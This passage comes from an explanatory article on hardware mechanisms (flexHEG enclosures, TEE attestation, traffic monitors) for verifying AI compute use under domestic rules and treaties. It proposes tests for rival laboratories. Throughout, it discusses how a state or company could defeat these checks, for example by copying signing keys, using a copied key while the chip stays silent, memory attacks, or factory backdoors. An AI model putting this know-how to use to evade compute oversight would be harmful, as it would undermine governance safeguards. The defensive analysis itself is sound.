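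The accelerator would then no longer depend on the host's CVM. Forging the host's attestation report would not help the prover, because the guarantee processor observes the data directly. The prover would have to attack the guarantee processor or steal its key.

The enclosure is meant to prevent that. A fine wire mesh could run through its walls, and drilling through the mesh would change the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery would keep the sensors running while the power was off. If the device detected an intrusion, it would erase its keys and other secrets. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance with a voltage surge. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and erasure circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

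The guarantee processor's software would need updates, and a malicious update could add a back door. This is another reason to require approval from several states. Devices could also stop working unless their owners installed updates regularly, such as every three months.

Placing the interlock closer to the AI chip lets it monitor more of the work but requires it to handle much more data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to its memory would take the equivalent of 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for its fast links to other GPUs and about 0.5% for its ordinary connection to the rest of the machine.

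They consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to start, because companies can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. A network card can monitor the traffic between servers but not everything that happens inside them. It could also read the GPU's memory, but a skilled attacker might falsify the data on its way to the card. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such access, so combining it with memory reads by the network card might require NVIDIA's help.

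### What its designers doubt, and how far it has come

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can check. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a prover might have to open thousands of devices.

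Only four devices on sale appear to have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US security standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the devices' protective enclosures work, probably because secrecy is part of the defence. Rival states could not both audit a design that depended on secrecy, so a device they both relied on might have to give up some of this protection.

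AI chips are also hard to keep in a sealed enclosure. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls or carry heat across them. Chips also break down. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, almost nine a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Each repair that required opening an enclosure would give the prover a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that an enclosure can stay shut after a few failures.

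The one flexHEG prototype they mention measures power use. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks, and in June Gloria Z still grouped flexHEG with proposals that have long lead times. Petrie and Aarne had outlined a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its separate projects add up to at least 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. They thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to fit to existing machines. On that estimate, a programme starting in late 2026 would miss their original 2027 target and might deliver between late 2028 and late 2030.

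Gomes thinks the main obstacle is getting a few chip companies to adopt such mechanisms. He accepts that older chips without them would stay in use for years, and compares this with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals over many years. The comparison is less reassuring for a ban on certain training runs, because a single run on old chips could be a serious violation.

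### Is it enough to find out afterwards?

O'Gara and colleagues call for anti-tamper techniques that could withstand attacks by anyone, including states. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs more than compliance for most actors and leaves evidence when a state does it. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency can make it risky for a state to divert uranium secretly, even though it can't physically prevent it.

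Ansari's argument depends on what different adversaries can do. He expects commercial actors mostly to exploit weak firmware or disguise their workloads, which good start-up checks and signed firmware can largely prevent. Well-resourced non-state groups could also measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage. States could open chips and edit their circuits with a focused ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. He therefore worries more about a state planting a back door in chips at the factory, where one change could affect a whole production run.

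A less demanding standard would also save time, and Ansari thinks there is little to spare. Physical inspection is possible now, and he expects attestation based on commercial TEEs in the near term. He thinks TEE attestation strong enough for governance still needs research, as do flexHEG and on-chip meters. If development and deployment take as long as he assumes, following Aarne and colleagues, on-chip mechanisms begun when he wrote would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Such mechanisms can be imposed because chip-making is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

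The nuclear comparison is weaker when a state copies a key than when it removes uranium from a store. An inspector can find that uranium is missing, but a copied key leaves the original in the chip. The cheap attacks on memory also weaken Ansari's ranking of adversaries, because a company could carry them out on its own servers.

A counter in the chip could reveal a copied key if the chip and the copy both kept signing, because they would eventually sign different reports with the same counter number. This could catch a thief who had copied somebody else's key, but a prover that owns the chip can avoid detection by stopping the chip from signing and using only the copy.

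Tamper-evidence can still work if nobody can reach the key without visibly damaging the enclosure. If inspectors had a 10% chance of noticing each opened enclosure, a prover that opened 50 would have only a 0.5% chance of escaping notice (0.9^50). However, this assumes that the chances of detection are independent. A state that found a way to open one enclosure without leaving a mark could probably do the same to all of them. The enclosure would also remain intact if the prover extracted the key through software, as researchers did with the root seed of an AMD Milan processor.

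Inspectors also have to learn of tampering in time. Gloria Z's example data centre could reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days at full speed, so inspectors who came every three months could find the broken seals long after the model was finished. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent signal that its enclosure is intact, so that inspectors can investigate as soon as a signal stops. A simple game-theory model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that a treaty could survive some delay if detection still came early enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%. The parties would also have to see a serious risk of catastrophe without an agreement and not value victory too highly.

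For verification, Ansari's standard is reasonable for the enclosure but too weak for the key. A verifier can accept that a state might break the enclosure, as long as breaking it destroys the key before anyone can copy it. Enforcing a rule is harder, because a state that openly abandons a treaty doesn't care whether inspectors see the damage. The device would have to disable the AI chip before the state could remove the controls.

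### Matching the hardware to the agreement

| Setting | Likely cheat | Who could certify keys | Suitable hardware | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company acting secretly | Existing vendors, supervised by the regulator | Commercial TEEs in registered, sealed servers | Recomputation, surprise inspections and penalties |
| Agreement among companies | A competitor acting secretly | Vendors that are not parties to the agreement | Commercial TEEs, preferably in independent data centres | Contracts and outside auditors |
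| Treaty between rivals, at first | A state with hundreds of specialists | Nobody that both sides fully trust | Monitoring devices outside the chips | Inspections, recomputation and intelligence |
| Treaty between rivals, later | The same state, perhaps acting openly | Certifiers from both sides | FlexHEG or something similar, if it withstands testing | The same outside checks |

Within one country, the regulator can punish a company that tampers and may have legal power over the vendor. Ansari considers TEE attestation a good fit for this setting, though he says the stronger version is not ready. Petrie and Aarne expect fear of whistleblowers to limit any cheating to a few trusted employees. This may be optimistic, since in their own example of Volkswagen, dozens of employees took part in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. The regulator should therefore also recompute some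 of the work. Even domestic regulation in the EU would depend on foreign, though allied, vendors.

An agreement among companies could use the same products, but choosing a vendor is more sensitive. Google designs the chips it trains its models on, so it would be vouching for itself if it certified their keys. Its competitors would want another body to certify those chips, or evidence from outside the chips. Ansari doubts that voluntary schemes could use anything that requires hardware changes.

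Rival states that want a treaty soon can't wait for flexHEG. Cankaya and colleagues propose a traffic-monitoring device that would let states start without agreeing on a vendor. The device is still conceptual, but all its parts, such as the optical splitters that copy the traffic, are either established technology or commercial hardware. The researchers estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which ordinary equipment could handle. A first demonstration would need only a server or rack on each side.

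FlexHEG could later reduce how much the inspectors need to see. Both states would have to help design it in order to trust it, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a participant could introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can defeat. Separate reviews and production monitored by both sides would reduce this risk but could not eliminate it.

### A test for rival laboratories

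Two laboratories in rival countries could each receive 100 sealed devices and six months to copy their keys. Each laboratory would leave half of its devices untouched and return all 100 to the other side, whose inspectors would try to identify the ones the laboratory had opened. The organisers would record how many keys each laboratory copied, how much each copy cost, and how many untouched devices the inspectors wrongly identified as opened.

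If neither laboratory copied a key, signed reports could become a main source of evidence in a treaty. If the laboratories copied keys but the inspectors found nearly every opened device, tamper-evidence would be enough for verification, provided inspections were frequent. If either laboratory copied keys without leaving a trace, the verifier could use reports from the prover's buildings only to support other evidence. A failure to copy keys would be less conclusive than a success, because a state might keep its best attack secret. Offering independent researchers a large reward would reduce this problem.

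A separate exercise could test the certifiers. The organisers would give teams from several countries 1,000 chips and a vendor's list of public keys, after adding some false keys to the list and altering a few of the chips. If the teams found the false keys by querying the chips themselves, states could share the power to certify. If they also found the altered chips, they would have much less need to trust the factory. If they could do neither without the vendor's help, certification would still ultimately depend on trusting the vendor, however many governments signed its certificates.
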